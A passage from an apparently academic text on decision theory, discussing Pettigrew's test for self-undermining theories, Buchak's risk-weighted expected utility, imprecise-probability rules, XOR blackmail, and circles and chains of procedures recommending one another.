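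There may be other reasons to doubt that there is a correct standard. *Realism and rationality* (Garfinkel, 2019) discusses the view that there are no objective facts about what anyone should do. If that view is right, Garfinkel suggests, people who work on the theory of rational choice may be like atheists who enthusiastically join theological debates. The question whether R_CDT is true would then have no answer, but people would still have to decide how to make their choices.

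## Decision theories that advise against their own use

In the cases so far, CDT recommended replacing itself because something predicted or copied the agent. Some other decision theories advise against their own use even when nobody is predicting the agent's choice, in decisions as ordinary as which shares to buy. Their defenders can't give the causal decision theorist's explanation, that an agent who changes her procedure in time will face better options. Pettigrew and colleagues argue that no theory of this kind can be correct.

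### Choosing a picking strategy

Their test concerns someone who does not yet know which decision she will face. Suppose an investor is about to sail round the world and leaves instructions with her stockbroker. She doesn't know which shares will be on offer, so her instructions must cover every choice that might come up. Such instructions form a picking strategy, a rule that fixes in advance which option to take in each possible decision.

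Choosing the instructions is a decision, so she can use her decision theory to make it. She scores each strategy by the results of its picks, taking into account how likely she thinks each decision is to come up. She then checks whether the best instructions match what her theory would tell her to choose in each case if she were there. The test assumes that the broker follows the instructions perfectly and that the instructions don't affect which shares come up or how any company performs.

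A theory may permit several options in the same decision. In that case several strategies match the theory, meaning that they never pick an option it rules out. Pettigrew's lecture handout of May 2025 grades theories by how they treat their matching strategies:

- A theory is *strongly self-recommending* if it permits all of them.
- A theory is *weakly self-undermining* if it rules out some of them.
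- A theory is *strongly self-undermining* if it rules out all of them.

If the investor's theory is weakly self-undermining, she would not want some of its users to choose for her. If it is strongly self-undermining, she would not want any of them to. How self-undermining the theory is depends on which decisions she expects, so a theory can pass the test for one person and fail it for another.

### Why expected utility theory passes

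Expected utility theory is strongly self-recommending whatever decisions a person expects, as long as the state of the world doesn't depend on what she does. To see why, let *p* give her probabilities for the possible states, let *μ* give her probabilities for the decisions she might face, and let *s*(*D*) be the option that strategy *s* picks in decision *D*. If the two sets of probabilities are independent, the expected utility of the strategy is

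EU(*s*) = Σ *μ*(*D*) × EU(*s*(*D*)),

where the sum runs over all the decisions and EU(*s*(*D*)) is the expected utility, according to *p*, of the option picked in *D*.

Changing the pick in one decision changes only that decision's term in the sum. The total is therefore highest when each pick has the highest expected utility available in its decision, which is the pick expected utility theory would recommend if that decision came up. For example, suppose there is a 30% chance of a choice between options worth 5.4 and 6, and a 70% chance of a choice between options worth 4 and 2. The best strategy scores 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.6. Picking the option worth 5.4 instead of 6 would lower the score by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, whatever the pick in the other decision.

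By the same reasoning, a strategy that departs from expected utility theory scores strictly lower, unless it departs only in decisions that have no chance of coming up. Pettigrew and colleagues extend the proof to cases where the offer is itself evidence, as when a broker mostly offers shares that are about to fall. The investor must then use the probabilities she would have after learning what was on offer. The proof does not cover Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the box are not independent of the agent's choice.

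### Risk-weighted expected utility

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make in a way that violates expected utility theory. The payoffs depend on which of 100 lottery tickets wins.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| 1B | £0 | £5m | £1m |
| 2A | £1m | £1m | £0 |
| 2B | £0 | £5m | £0 |

Many people prefer 1A to 1B, because 1A makes them rich for certain, but prefer 2B to 2A, because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for £5m. No assignment of utilities makes both preferences maximise expected utility. Tickets 12 to 100 can't affect either comparison, because they pay the same under 1A as under 1B, and the same under 2A as under 2B. The other eleven tickets pay the same under 2A as under 1A, and the same under 2B as under 1B.

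The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that such preferences can be rational, and defends a theory that allows them, risk-weighted expected utility (REU). As Buchak explains in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, people differ in how much weight they give to what happens in the worse cases, as well as in what they want and believe. REU represents this attitude by a risk function *r*, which turns each probability into a number from 0 to 1, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. To value an option, one lists its possible results from worst to best, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, starts with the utility of the worst, and adds each further gain in utility, weighted by *r* of the chance of getting at least that much:

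REU = *u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*P*(at least *x*₂)) × [*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*P*(*x*ₙ)) × [*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)].

If *r*(*x*) = *x*, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak often uses an imaginary agent called Rhoda, whose risk function is *r*(*x*) = *x*². Rhoda is cautious. She values a coin toss for a utility of 100 or 0 at 0.5² × 100 = 25, though its expected utility is 50.

Suppose £0, £1m and £5m have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for Rhoda. She then values 1A at 1 and 1B at 0.99² + 0.1² ≈ 0.99. She values 2A at 0.11² ≈ 0.012 and 2B at 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. So she prefers 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A, as many people do.

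Pettigrew and colleagues use these preferences to construct a case in which REU fails their test. Rhoda can choose between two investments. Safe pays £1m whatever happens. Risky pays £5m unless a certain company goes bankrupt, in which case it pays nothing, and she thinks the chance of this is 1 in 11. If she faces the choice, Safe is worth 1 to her and Risky is worth 2 × (10/11)² ≈ 1.65, so she takes Risky.

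Now suppose she has to leave the broker instructions. She thinks there is an 11% chance that he will be able to offer her this choice, and she will receive £1m if he can't. If she tells him to take Safe, she is certain to get £1m. If she tells him to take Risky, she has a 1% chance of nothing, a 10% chance of £5m and an 89% chance of £1m. These are the prospects in 1A and 1B, so she tells him to take Safe.

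| When Rhoda decides | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the choice | 1 | 1.65 |
| Leaving instructions | 1 | 0.99 |

The reversal happens because squaring shrinks small probabilities much more than large ones. When Rhoda faces the choice, £5m is the likely result, and its probability of 0.91 gets a weight of 0.83. When she leaves instructions, £5m is an unlikely bonus on top of a very likely £1m, and its probability of 0.10 gets a weight of 0.01. In both cases, the chance of getting nothing gets a weight of about twice its probability. Leaving instructions early therefore makes Risky much less attractive but only slightly less dangerous.

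Only one strategy matches REU in this case, and REU rules it out, so REU is strongly self-undermining for someone with Rhoda's expectations. On some modest assumptions, the same is true of any theory that permits the Allais preferences. If a theory favours Safe when the choice comes up, we can change the case so that the investor gets nothing when the broker has no offer. The instructions then have the prospects in 2A and 2B, so the theory favours the instruction to choose Risky. If a theory is indifferent between Safe and Risky when the choice comes up, adding £1 to Risky should make it favour Risky without changing the investor's preference about the instructions.

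### Rules for imprecise probabilities

Other rivals to expected utility theory are meant for people who can't put a single number on their uncertainty. For example, a person may be willing to say only that the chance of a coup in some country is between 5% and 40%. Decision theorists often represent these *imprecise credences* by a set of probability functions, each of which assigns exact probabilities that the person does not rule out. They disagree about how she should choose.

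Under a rule called *Γ-Maximin*, she finds the lowest expected utility that any function in her set gives to each option, and takes the option for which that minimum is highest. For example, in a case based on one by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball. Utility is proportional to money.

| Option | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
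|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1E | £10 | £0 | £0 | £3.33 |
| 1F | £1 | £11 | £1 | £1.00 |
| 2E | £11 | £1 | £11 | £4.33 |
| 2F | £0 | £10 | £10 | £6.67 |

As people often do, a person who uses Γ-Maximin picks 1E over 1F and 2F over 2E, because she knows the odds of winning with 1E and 2F. But suppose she has to leave instructions for both choices and thinks she is equally likely to face either one. Whatever the colour of the ball, instructions to pick 1E and 2F are worth £5 on average, while instructions to pick 1F and 2E are worth £6. She therefore prefers the second set, which reverses both of her choices. This makes Γ-Maximin strongly self-undermining in this case, although Pettigrew's handout listed it as only weakly so.

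The two other rules that Pettigrew and colleagues consider do better. Under *E-Admissibility*, a person rejects an option if every function in her set ranks some alternative above it, even if that alternative differs between functions. Under *Maximality*, which is more lenient, she rejects an option only if every function ranks the same alternative above it.

The difference matters when someone chooses a strategy. Suppose one forecaster tells a farmer that the chance of a drought is 60%, and another tells her it is 40%. She takes both figures seriously, but nothing in between. She will get one of two equally likely offers. One is a choice between £10 for sure and £20 if there is a drought, and the other is a choice between £10 for sure and £20 if there isn't. Whichever offer she gets, both rules permit either option, because each option is better on one of the forecasts.

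| Strategy | Value at 60% | Value at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure £10 | £10 | £10 |
| Bet only if the offer is on a drought | £11 | £9 |
| Bet only if the offer is on no drought | £9 | £11 |
| Always bet | £10 | £10 |

E-Admissibility rules out always taking the sure £10, because that strategy is not the best in either column. It also rules out always betting, as well as tossing a coin when the offer comes, which is worth £10 in both columns. The farmer has to choose one forecaster and follow that forecaster's figure whichever offer she gets. Maximality permits all four strategies in the table, since none is better than another in both columns.

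Pettigrew and colleagues prove the general result that if every probability function in a person's set treats the decision she will face as independent of the state of the world, E-Admissibility permits only strategies that maximise expected utility according to one function in the set. It permits some matching strategies but usually rules out others, so it is only weakly self-undermining. A defender can reply that this is no fault, because settling such questions in a coordinated way has value. Pettigrew and colleagues allow this, but wonder how far the resulting view differs from a permissive version of expected utility theory, on which people must have precise probabilities but the evidence leaves open which ones.

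A similar result for Maximality requires stronger assumptions. The person must have precise probabilities for the decisions she might face, and must be certain that two options won't tie for the highest expected utility. Maximality then permits only the strategies of someone who maximises expected utility. Without those assumptions, Maximality may rule out much less. In the urn case, it rules out picking 1E and 2F if both choices are equally likely, but rules out no strategy if the chance of facing the first choice is 10%.

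These conclusions are milder than those of Pettigrew's 2023 draft, which counted both E-Admissibility and Maximality as self-undermining and claimed that such results rule a theory out as an account of rational choice. In the draft, a person does not know which of several permitted options she will take, but each function in her set gives a definite probability to each possibility, so relative to any one function, her choice is much like a coin toss. The 2025 article also considers people who settle in advance how they will pick, and finds that both rules permit some of their strategies. It calls the results for these two rules "challenges" about how to use them.

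### The argument from correctness

Rhoda's theory tells her to instruct her broker to do something that it would not have her do herself. The philosopher David Lewis described a similar oddity in another context, comparing it to a consumer magazine that recommends a rival magazine and rates itself unacceptable. Readers could not completely trust such a magazine, but it might still be right about toasters. Pettigrew and colleagues therefore need an argument that a self-undermining theory is false. In outline, it is:

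1. Suppose that theory T is correct, so that it rules out all and only the options that are impermissible.
2. T rules out picking as T directs.
3. So it is impermissible to pick as T directs.
4. It can't be impermissible to pick as the correct theory directs.
5. So T is not correct.

Line 4 resembles No Self-Effacement, the principle that a standard is false if people should not use the procedure that goes with it. That principle failed for the nurse who followed a protocol to avoid her own mistakes, and in the world where Satan punished people for believing the truth. Neither refutes line 4 as Pettigrew and colleagues use it. In their cases, applying the theory takes no time or effort and never goes wrong, and nobody rewards or punishes the investor for how she chooses, yet REU still advises Rhoda against picking as it directs. This makes line 4 much more plausible than No Self-Effacement.

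If the argument succeeds, it shows that REU is false, but not that Rhoda's instructions are better than the choice she would have made herself. Her only reason to prefer Safe when leaving instructions was that REU ranked it higher, and if REU is false, that ranking may be wrong too. Expected utility theory favours Risky both times. With the same utilities, Risky's expected utility is about 1.82 when she faces the choice and 1.09 when she leaves instructions, compared with 1 for Safe in both cases. So if expected utility theory is true, REU correctly recommends Risky when she faces the choice, but wrongly recommends telling the broker to take Safe.

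The argument from correctness therefore can't support the recommendation inference. The inference needs A to be good, so that its recommendation of B carries weight, whereas the argument uses that recommendation to show that A is false. Expected utility theory passes the argument's test, but this doesn't show that the theory is true. Pettigrew and colleagues point out that a theory that permits everything would also pass.

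### Defences of self-undermining theories

A defender of REU might say that it applies only to ordinary choices, such as which shares to buy, and not to choices among picking strategies. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that the theory's supporters present it as an account of all decisions. Limiting it would also look arbitrary, because every choice among strategies has an ordinary counterpart. Rhoda's choice of instructions has exactly the same probabilities and payoffs as the choice between lotteries 1A and 1B, and people proposed such theories partly to handle those lotteries. The defender would have to explain why the theory applies when Rhoda buys a ticket but not when she writes to her broker.

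Alternatively, perhaps Rhoda should change her mind about the company when she learns that she faces the choice. If she then thought bankruptcy more likely, she might take Safe, as her instructions require. Several standard arguments against changing one's probabilities in this way assume that rational people maximise expected utility, so a supporter of REU need not accept them. But Rhoda prefers Safe only if she puts the chance of bankruptcy above 29%, and she started at 9%. She would have to more than triple her estimate because of an offer that she herself considers no evidence about the company. Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge that this defence is available, but they find it hard to accept.

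The defence they take most seriously is that their examples depend on unusual expectations. They chose the 11% chance and the £1m consolation to produce a conflict. If Rhoda thought she had more than about a 22% chance of getting the choice, she would tell her broker to take Risky, and the conflict would disappear. A defender of her theory could then ask why it should matter that the theory would fail for someone with different expectations.

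One answer compares the test with Dutch book arguments, which show that people whose probabilities don't fit together would accept a set of bets that is sure to lose them money. Many philosophers think it doesn't matter that few people will ever be offered those bets, because the bets only reveal an inconsistency that was already there. Pettigrew and colleagues suggest that the investor's instructions might reveal an inconsistency in the same way, though Pettigrew has argued elsewhere that the mere existence of such bets does not show that anyone is irrational.

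They also looked for failures under more natural expectations, those of people who know they will choose between two options but not how good the options will be. They tried 25 ways of spreading probability over the possible payoffs, combined with nine probabilities for the state of the world and fifteen risk functions, some cautious and some adventurous. In each case, REU ranked some other strategy above the ones that matched its own recommendations. They have no general proof, and they concede that no proof could cover every set of expectations, because if someone is certain which decision she will face, her theory will always rank following its recommendation at least as high as any other strategy.

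Suppose that Verity, who gives the tennis player Paolini a one-in-three chance of winning, is offered a bet that pays £10 if Paolini wins. She now has Rhoda's risk function and no longer maximises expected utility. If she decides after hearing the price, she will pay up to *r*(1/3) × £10, or about £1.11. But if she has to choose a policy beforehand, and thinks every price from £0 to £10 equally likely, then by REU her own policy is worth about minus 7p, while refusing to buy at any price is worth zero. She would rather have someone who never bets decide for her than someone exactly like herself. Being unsure of a price is ordinary, so the defence that such cases require unusual expectations is weaker than it first appears.

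### Making a plan and keeping to it

Rhoda could avoid the conflict by deciding on Safe in advance and taking it when the choice came up, even if Risky then looked better. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*. Buchak uses it to answer the objection that people who follow REU sometimes make a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off. She also offers *sophisticated choice* as an alternative for those who regard a person as a succession of selves, each in charge of only her own decisions. On that view, Rhoda should predict what her later selves will do and plan around them.

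Sophisticated choice can lead people to turn down free information. Suppose that Rhoda will choose between lotteries 1A and 1B, and someone offers to pay her £1 to hear first whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, she will want 1B, which would then give her a 10 in 11 chance of £5m. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to choosing 1B with an extra £1, and she prefers 1A, so she refuses. She would certainly have been better off taking the £1, listening and choosing 1A anyway. Buchak replies that, if each self controls only her own choice, no self ever had that option. She compares the selves to separate people who each do their best and still end up with a result none of them wanted.

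This reply doesn't help with the picking-strategy test because, as Pettigrew points out, the test does not depend on combining choices made at different times. In Rhoda's case, the only self who makes a decision is the one who writes to the broker.

Resolute choice removes the conflict, but it changes the decision procedure, even though the formula is the same. A resolute Rhoda applies REU to whole strategies, not to the choice in front of her, and then follows the highest-ranked strategy, much as Eve would have done in Meacham's committal decision theory. Pettigrew makes a related point about decision rules for imprecise probabilities. If people use one of those rules to choose a strategy and then stick to it, the result is a version of the view that they may adopt any of several precise probability functions.

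The resolute procedure also makes old expectations surprisingly important. Suppose two investors who share Rhoda's tastes and agree about the company now face the choice. A year ago, one thought she had an 11% chance of facing it, and the other thought 30%. If each keeps to the plan that was best then, the first takes Safe and the second takes Risky, although their present situations are the same. Someone who thinks that people should evaluate their lives as a whole might accept this, but it is a substantial claim about rationality, and few people would have guessed that a taste for caution committed them to it.

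### The disagreement behind the test

Pettigrew and colleagues recommend their test partly because, they say, it avoids a clash of intuitions between people who are sure that the Allais preferences are rational and people who are sure that they are not. The test probably does not avoid this clash. They show that a theory will fail it whenever the theory violates the Independence Principle, which requires that someone who prefers one option to another should still prefer it when both are combined with the same chance of some third outcome. Supporters of REU deliberately reject this principle. They think that the danger in a gamble depends on everything else that might happen, so they expect Rhoda's view of Risky to change when the near-certainty of £1m disappears.

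The test still shows what rejecting the principle involves. If Rhoda could telephone her broker when the offer arrived, she would cancel her instructions, although she wrote them for exactly this situation and has since learned nothing about the company and come to want nothing new. Cancelling them seems harder to defend than a pair of preferences about lottery tickets. But someone who accepts this result has not contradicted herself, and line 4 of the argument from correctness is an intuition that she may not share.

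### Whether self-defeat is a reason to reject a theory

In *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, Fullhart (2023) argues that philosophers are too quick to reject theories that defeat their own aims. He focuses on what he calls direct self-defeat, in which people follow a theory successfully but achieve its aims less well than they could have by acting differently. He assumes they know the relevant facts, so a reasonable bet that loses doesn't count.

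One of his examples, adapted from Parfit, is a Russian nobleman who is a keen left-winger at 20 and knows that he will be an equally keen right-winger at 60. At 20 he can sign a contract to give $50,000 of a future inheritance to the left, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to the right. At each age he most wants to give only to his own side, but he would rather give nothing than give to both, since the gifts would cancel out. If he always does what best satisfies his present preferences, he will give to both.

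Self-defeat in this sense concerns the results of following a theory, whereas a self-undermining theory rules out a policy of following it. A theory can have either feature without the other, as an example from Pettigrew's handout helps to show. A very cautious woman with the risk function *r*(*x*) = *x*³ thinks Paolini has an even chance of winning. A bookmaker offers her a bet that gains £2 if Paolini wins and loses £1 otherwise, then a bet that gains £2 if Paolini loses and loses £1 otherwise. Taking both would make her £1 for certain, but she refuses both because each bet on its own is worth −1 + 3 × 0.5³ ≈ −0.63 to her. REU is self-defeating here in Fullhart's sense.

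But suppose she chooses a policy beforehand and thinks it equally likely that both bets will be on Paolini to win. Accepting everything is then worth about −0.69 to her and refusing everything is worth 0, and Pettigrew reports that she prefers refusing to any other policy she could carry out. So her way of choosing is acceptable under REU, even though it may cost her a guaranteed pound. By contrast, REU rules out Rhoda's way of choosing, but she makes only one investment, and no alternative to it is certain to leave her better off.

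Fullhart's arguments still bear on the dispute. He answers the charge that a self-defeating theory is inconsistent by arguing that its verdicts concern different sets of options. When the nobleman considers a single gift, his options are to give it or not, but when he considers his whole life, his options are the possible combinations of gifts. A theory can therefore consistently imply that he should make each gift, considered alone, and that he should not make both.

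Rhoda can give the same reply. Choosing an investment is not the same as choosing instructions, so REU can consistently favour Risky in one case and Safe in the other. This distinction also exposes an ambiguity in line 4, where "picking as the correct theory directs" might mean making the right choice whenever one comes up or adopting a policy of doing so. A correct theory would contradict itself if it ruled out the choices it requires, but it is less clear that it would do so if it ruled out the policy.

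Fullhart thinks people should always act on the verdict about the single choice, because it takes account of information that the verdict about the whole plan ignores. For example, a teenager's parents will buy her a car if she completes 1,000 chores over the summer. She would rather do them all and get the car than do none, but she knows that she will almost certainly miss at least one. Fullhart thinks she should not start, and should go out on the lake with her friends instead. The plan of finishing every chore looks good only if one ignores what she knows about herself. He adds that the verdict about the whole plan still matters for blame. A professor who could easily review a student's paper, but knows that he would watch James Bond films instead, should decline the job, but the student may still blame him for being unwilling to do it.

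This part of his case supports REU less well. The teenager knows something that the plan ignores, and the nobleman's preferences have changed by the time he is 60. Rhoda learns only that her choice has come up, and her instructions already covered that event, so she can't dismiss them on the grounds that she knew less when she gave them. Fullhart's argument therefore defends REU against the charge of inconsistency, but it gives her no reason to trust her present preference for Risky over her earlier preference for Safe.

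Fullhart also limits his conclusion to theories of what people should do all things considered. He allows that a theory of some narrower subject might have to avoid self-defeat, but says that anyone who thinks so must explain what is special about that subject. Pettigrew and colleagues have such an explanation for self-undermining decision theories. They regard a decision theory as an account of how to choose means to one's ends, whatever those are, and using a decision theory is itself such a means. It is therefore fair to ask of a decision theory, though not of a theory of colour or chess, whether it recommends its own use. A decision theory's failure to do so counts against it, but how much depends on line 4, which a supporter of REU can still deny.

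## Chains and circles of recommendation

When REU advises Rhoda against picking as it directs, it ranks some other way of picking higher. She could adopt that one, apply it to the same question, adopt whatever it recommends, and so on. If a recommendation to switch always led to a better procedure, each switch would be an improvement. No series of switches could then end where it began, because "better than" can't run in a circle by any single standard.

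If sponsors pay people to switch, two decision procedures can each recommend the other. Suppose a calculator company pays $1,000 to any clerk who stops guessing and buys a calculator, and a radio station pays $1,000 to any clerk who gives up her calculator and guesses. A clerk who guesses at the costs and benefits will conclude that she should switch to a calculator, and a clerk who works them out on a calculator will conclude that she should switch to guessing.

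For these clerks, the recommendation inference leads to a contradiction if we assume only that guessing is a good procedure. Guessing recommends the calculator, so the calculator is superior to guessing. Anything superior to a good procedure is presumably good too, so the inference also applies to the calculator. The calculator recommends guessing, so guessing is superior to the calculator.

A defender of the inference could conclude that neither method was good, but the two payments don't affect how well a calculator adds. Excluding payments for switching is more reasonable, since they have nothing to do with the choices a procedure produces. A fair test needs cases where people's only reason to switch is how the procedures choose.

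### The termite letter

CDT and EDT each seem to recommend switching to the other in some problems. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that the predictor has not yet examined has reason to become a one-boxer, as an EDT agent already is. In another problem, an EDT agent has reason to start behaving like a CDT agent.

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and very accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

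- she has no termites and will pay;
- she has termites and won't pay.

The letter explains this and asks for the money. The case is called XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". *Termite dilemma*, an online entry on the case, objects to the name because the predictor did not put the termites there and so isn't blackmailing anyone in the usual sense.

Once the letter arrives, an EDT agent pays. Given the letter, paying is a sure sign that she has no termites and will lose only $1,000, while refusing is a sure sign that she will lose $1,000,000. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't change whether she has termites.

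Soares and Levinstein prefer this case to the smoking lesion because a familiar defence of EDT doesn't work here. In the smoking case, an agent who notices her own craving already has the evidence of the lesion that smoking would give her, so EDT can let her smoke. Knowing herself well doesn't help the homeowner, because even if she is nearly certain that she will pay, she still regards refusing as a sign of termites.

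Before any letter arrives, the same EDT agent would rather be someone who refuses. Suppose the chance of termites is 1% and the predictor is never wrong.

| Disposition | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Before the letter comes, becoming a refuser is not evidence of termites, so an EDT agent calculates these losses just as a CDT agent would. She would pay up to $990 to become a refuser. Refusing becomes evidence of termites only after the letter comes, because the predictor writes to refusers only when they have termites.

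In an earlier version of the case by Soares and Fallenstein, an artificial agent stands to lose $150 million if a company has a scandal, which has a 0.4% chance of happening. The letter demands $100 million. If the agent is disposed to pay, it can expect to lose $100.2 million (99.6% of $100 million plus 0.4% of $150 million), compared with $0.6 million if it is disposed to refuse.

### What CDT and EDT recommend to each other

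It is tempting to say that CDT recommends EDT and EDT recommends CDT. The expected payoffs show that this isn't quite right.

| What the agent expects to face | Behaving as EDT directs | Behaving as CDT directs |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, before the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| The termite letter, before it is sent | −$10,990 | −$10,000 |

CDT and EDT agents would both accept all four figures. Both rank one-boxing higher if they expect Newcomb's problem and refusing higher if they expect the letter. Each theory therefore recommends the other's behaviour in one kind of case. This depends on what the agent expects, not on any difference in how the two theories rank each other. Someone who applied the recommendation inference to each row but ignored the first column would conclude that each theory is better than the other.

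Neither CDT nor EDT recommends the other as a whole. A CDT agent who could install any procedure would choose son-of-CDT. She would reject EDT because it pays the letter-writer and takes one box even if the predictor has already looked. An EDT agent would reject CDT because it takes both boxes. According to *Naturalized induction*, an online essay by an author sympathetic to EDT, EDT recommends immediately becoming "updateless", that is, sticking to the policy that looked best before any further evidence came in.

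In both rows of the table, these two successors take one box and ignore the letter, as an FDT agent would. Their agreement is weaker evidence for FDT than it might seem, because it covers only events that are still to come. If the predictor looked at the agent yesterday and the opaque box is still closed, son-of-CDT takes both boxes and EDT's successor takes one. CDT and EDT agree about the future because an agent's choice is usually evidence about the same future events that it influences.

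### Two investors who would rather trade places

REU allows real circles, in which two procedures recommend each other to people who have the same beliefs and values and face the same decisions.

Rhoda would take Risky if she faced the choice, but with only an 11% chance of facing it, she tells her broker to take Safe. Suppose a second investor, Ines, also follows REU and agrees with Rhoda about every probability and utility, but has a different risk function. REU permits any function that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Ines gives a lot of weight to small chances of great gain and of disaster, like someone who buys both lottery tickets and insurance. Her function turns a chance of 10% into a weight of 0.30, a chance of 10 in 11 into 0.45, and a chance of 99% into 0.90.

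| Investor | Risky, facing the choice | Risky, leaving instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Rhoda | 1.65 | 0.99 |
| Ines | 0.90 | 1.20 |

Safe is worth 1 to both of them at both times. Ines would therefore take Safe herself but tells her broker to take Risky. When they write their instructions, each would rather have the other make her choice. Nobody is paying them to switch or predicting what they will do.

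If these recommendations always pointed to the better procedure, Rhoda's way of picking would be both better and worse than Ines's. At least one of them must be giving bad advice, but the circle doesn't show which. By the standard of expected utility theory, Risky is better at both times, so Rhoda would choose well but advise badly, and Ines would do the reverse. How well a procedure makes ordinary choices is therefore a poor guide to how well it recommends procedures, even when it uses the same formula for both.

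Circles are familiar from arguments about irrational preferences. Pettigrew describes someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. She picks B over A, pays a small fee to swap B for C, pays again to swap C for A, and ends up with something she could have had for nothing. Her own preferences form a circle, whereas Rhoda and Ines each give every strategy a number, so neither of their rankings can. The circle in their case comes from using two rankings, since Rhoda's puts Ines's strategy above Rhoda's own and Ines's does the reverse. In this respect, "recommends switching to" is less like "is taller than" and more like "admires", since two people can each admire the other more than themselves.

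If Rhoda acquired Ines's risk function before writing to her broker, she would have a reason to pay to get her old one back. She would lose money as surely as the person with circular preferences, even though each purchase would look worthwhile when she made it.

### A chain of successors

Recommendations can also form a chain that never returns to its start. Pettigrew shows that someone who follows REU and is about to face a bet at an unknown price will always prefer some other decision procedure, unless her risk function is neutral. His lecture handout stops there, but we can work out which procedure hers recommends, which one that procedure recommends, and so on.

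Suppose a bet pays 1 unit of utility if it wins, the agent's probability of winning is *p*, and every price from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Her risk function is *r*(*x*) = *x*ᵏ, where *k* = 1 gives ordinary expected utility and higher values of *k* make her more cautious. If she sees a price *t*, buying is worth *p*ᵏ − *t* to her, so she buys whenever *t* is below *p*ᵏ. Each value of *k* gives a different cut-off, so choosing a successor of this kind amounts to choosing the highest price *c* at which it will buy.

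The worst result of a policy with cut-off *c* is to buy at a price just under *c* and lose. From there the results climb to zero, then to 1 − *c*, the smallest possible win, and finally to 1. By the REU formula, the policy is therefore worth

V(*c*) = −*c* + ∫₀ᶜ *r*(1 − (1 − *p*)*s*) d*s* + (1 − *c*) × *r*(*pc*) + ∫₀ᶜ *r*(*ps*) d*s*.

For an agent with *k* = 2 who thinks the bet has an 80% chance of winning, this comes to

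V(*c*) = 0.44*c*² − 0.4133*c*³.

Her own cut-off is 0.8² = 0.64, but V is highest when *c* is about 0.71, the cut-off of a less cautious agent with *k* ≈ 1.54. By the same calculation, that agent would favour *k* ≈ 1.22, and an agent with that value would favour *k* ≈ 1.08. The next value is about 1.03, and the chain approaches expected utility theory, which recommends itself.

| Procedure | Highest price it pays | Value to the first agent (*k* = 2) |
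|---|---|---|
| *k* = 2 | 0.64 | 0.0719 |
| *k* ≈ 1.54 | 0.71 | 0.0739 |
| *k* ≈ 1.22 | 0.76 | 0.0726 |
| *k* ≈ 1.08 | 0.79 | 0.0711 |
| *k* = 1 (expected utility) | 0.80 | 0.0700 |

The last column shows how the first agent ranks these procedures. She ranks the first two successors above her own procedure, the third below it, and expected utility theory lower still. Each step in the chain follows the advice of the procedure in use at the time, but the chain leads to a procedure that the first agent considers worse than her own.

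Unlike "is worse than", "recommends switching to" is not transitive. A can recommend switching to B, and B can recommend switching to C, even if A does not recommend switching to C. The table gives an example. Offered a straight choice, the agent with *k* = 2 would switch to *k* ≈ 1.54. An agent with *k* ≈ 1.54 would switch to expected utility theory, which is worth 0.1641 to her, against 0.1634 for staying as she is. But the agent with *k* = 2 would refuse to switch to expected utility theory.

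Pettigrew's 2023 draft contains the same pattern in a different setting. He supposes that an agent will choose between two options whose payoffs can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on which of two states is actual, and that the first state has a 30% chance. An agent with *k* = 2 then prefers any value of *k* between about 1.2 and 2 to her own, but does not prefer expected utility theory. An agent with *k* = 1.5 prefers values between about 1.05 and 1.5. So an agent with *k* = 2 would switch to 1.5, and from there to 1.1, but would not switch from 2 to 1.1 directly. Unlike these cautious agents, an adventurous agent with *k* = 0.5 would switch directly to expected utility theory, because she prefers any value up to about 1.1 to her own.

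In some chains, the first rule also ranks the last above itself. For one set of imprecise probabilities and choices among three options, Pettigrew finds that Maximality ranks E-Admissibility above itself, and that both rank a third rule above themselves. The third rule is to maximise expected utility using the probability halfway between the two extremes. A user of Maximality could therefore follow the chain to its end and approve of the result. But she would have to compare the last rule with her own to know this, because it does not follow from each rule recommending the next.

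The failure of transitivity also affects which procedures an agent should adopt. Suppose the agent with *k* = 2 can install the procedure with *k* ≈ 1.54, which will be free to replace itself. If she expects one more replacement, she should still install it, because 0.0726 is more than 0.0719. If she expects two or more, she should keep *k* = 2. She would most prefer to install the successor and prevent it from replacing itself.

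### Where a chain leads

The first agent favours a less cautious successor only because she thinks the bet is likely to win. When she sees an offer of the bet at 0.64, she is indifferent between buying and not buying. Squaring then gives winning a weight of 0.8 times its actual probability and losing a weight of 1.8 times. When she evaluates the same purchase as one part of a policy, the weights are about 1.02 and 1.87 times the actual probabilities. The weight on winning rises more than the weight on losing, so she wants her future self to pay a little more.

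If the bet has only a 30% chance of winning, her own cut-off is 0.09. A purchase at that price gives the chance of winning 0.3 times its probability when she sees the price, but only about 0.05 times when she is choosing a policy, because a win is then a remote possibility. The chance of losing goes from 1.3 times its probability to about 1.94. The value of a policy is now

V(*c*) = −0.61*c*² + 0.1033*c*³,

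which is negative for every cut-off above zero. She would rather never bet.

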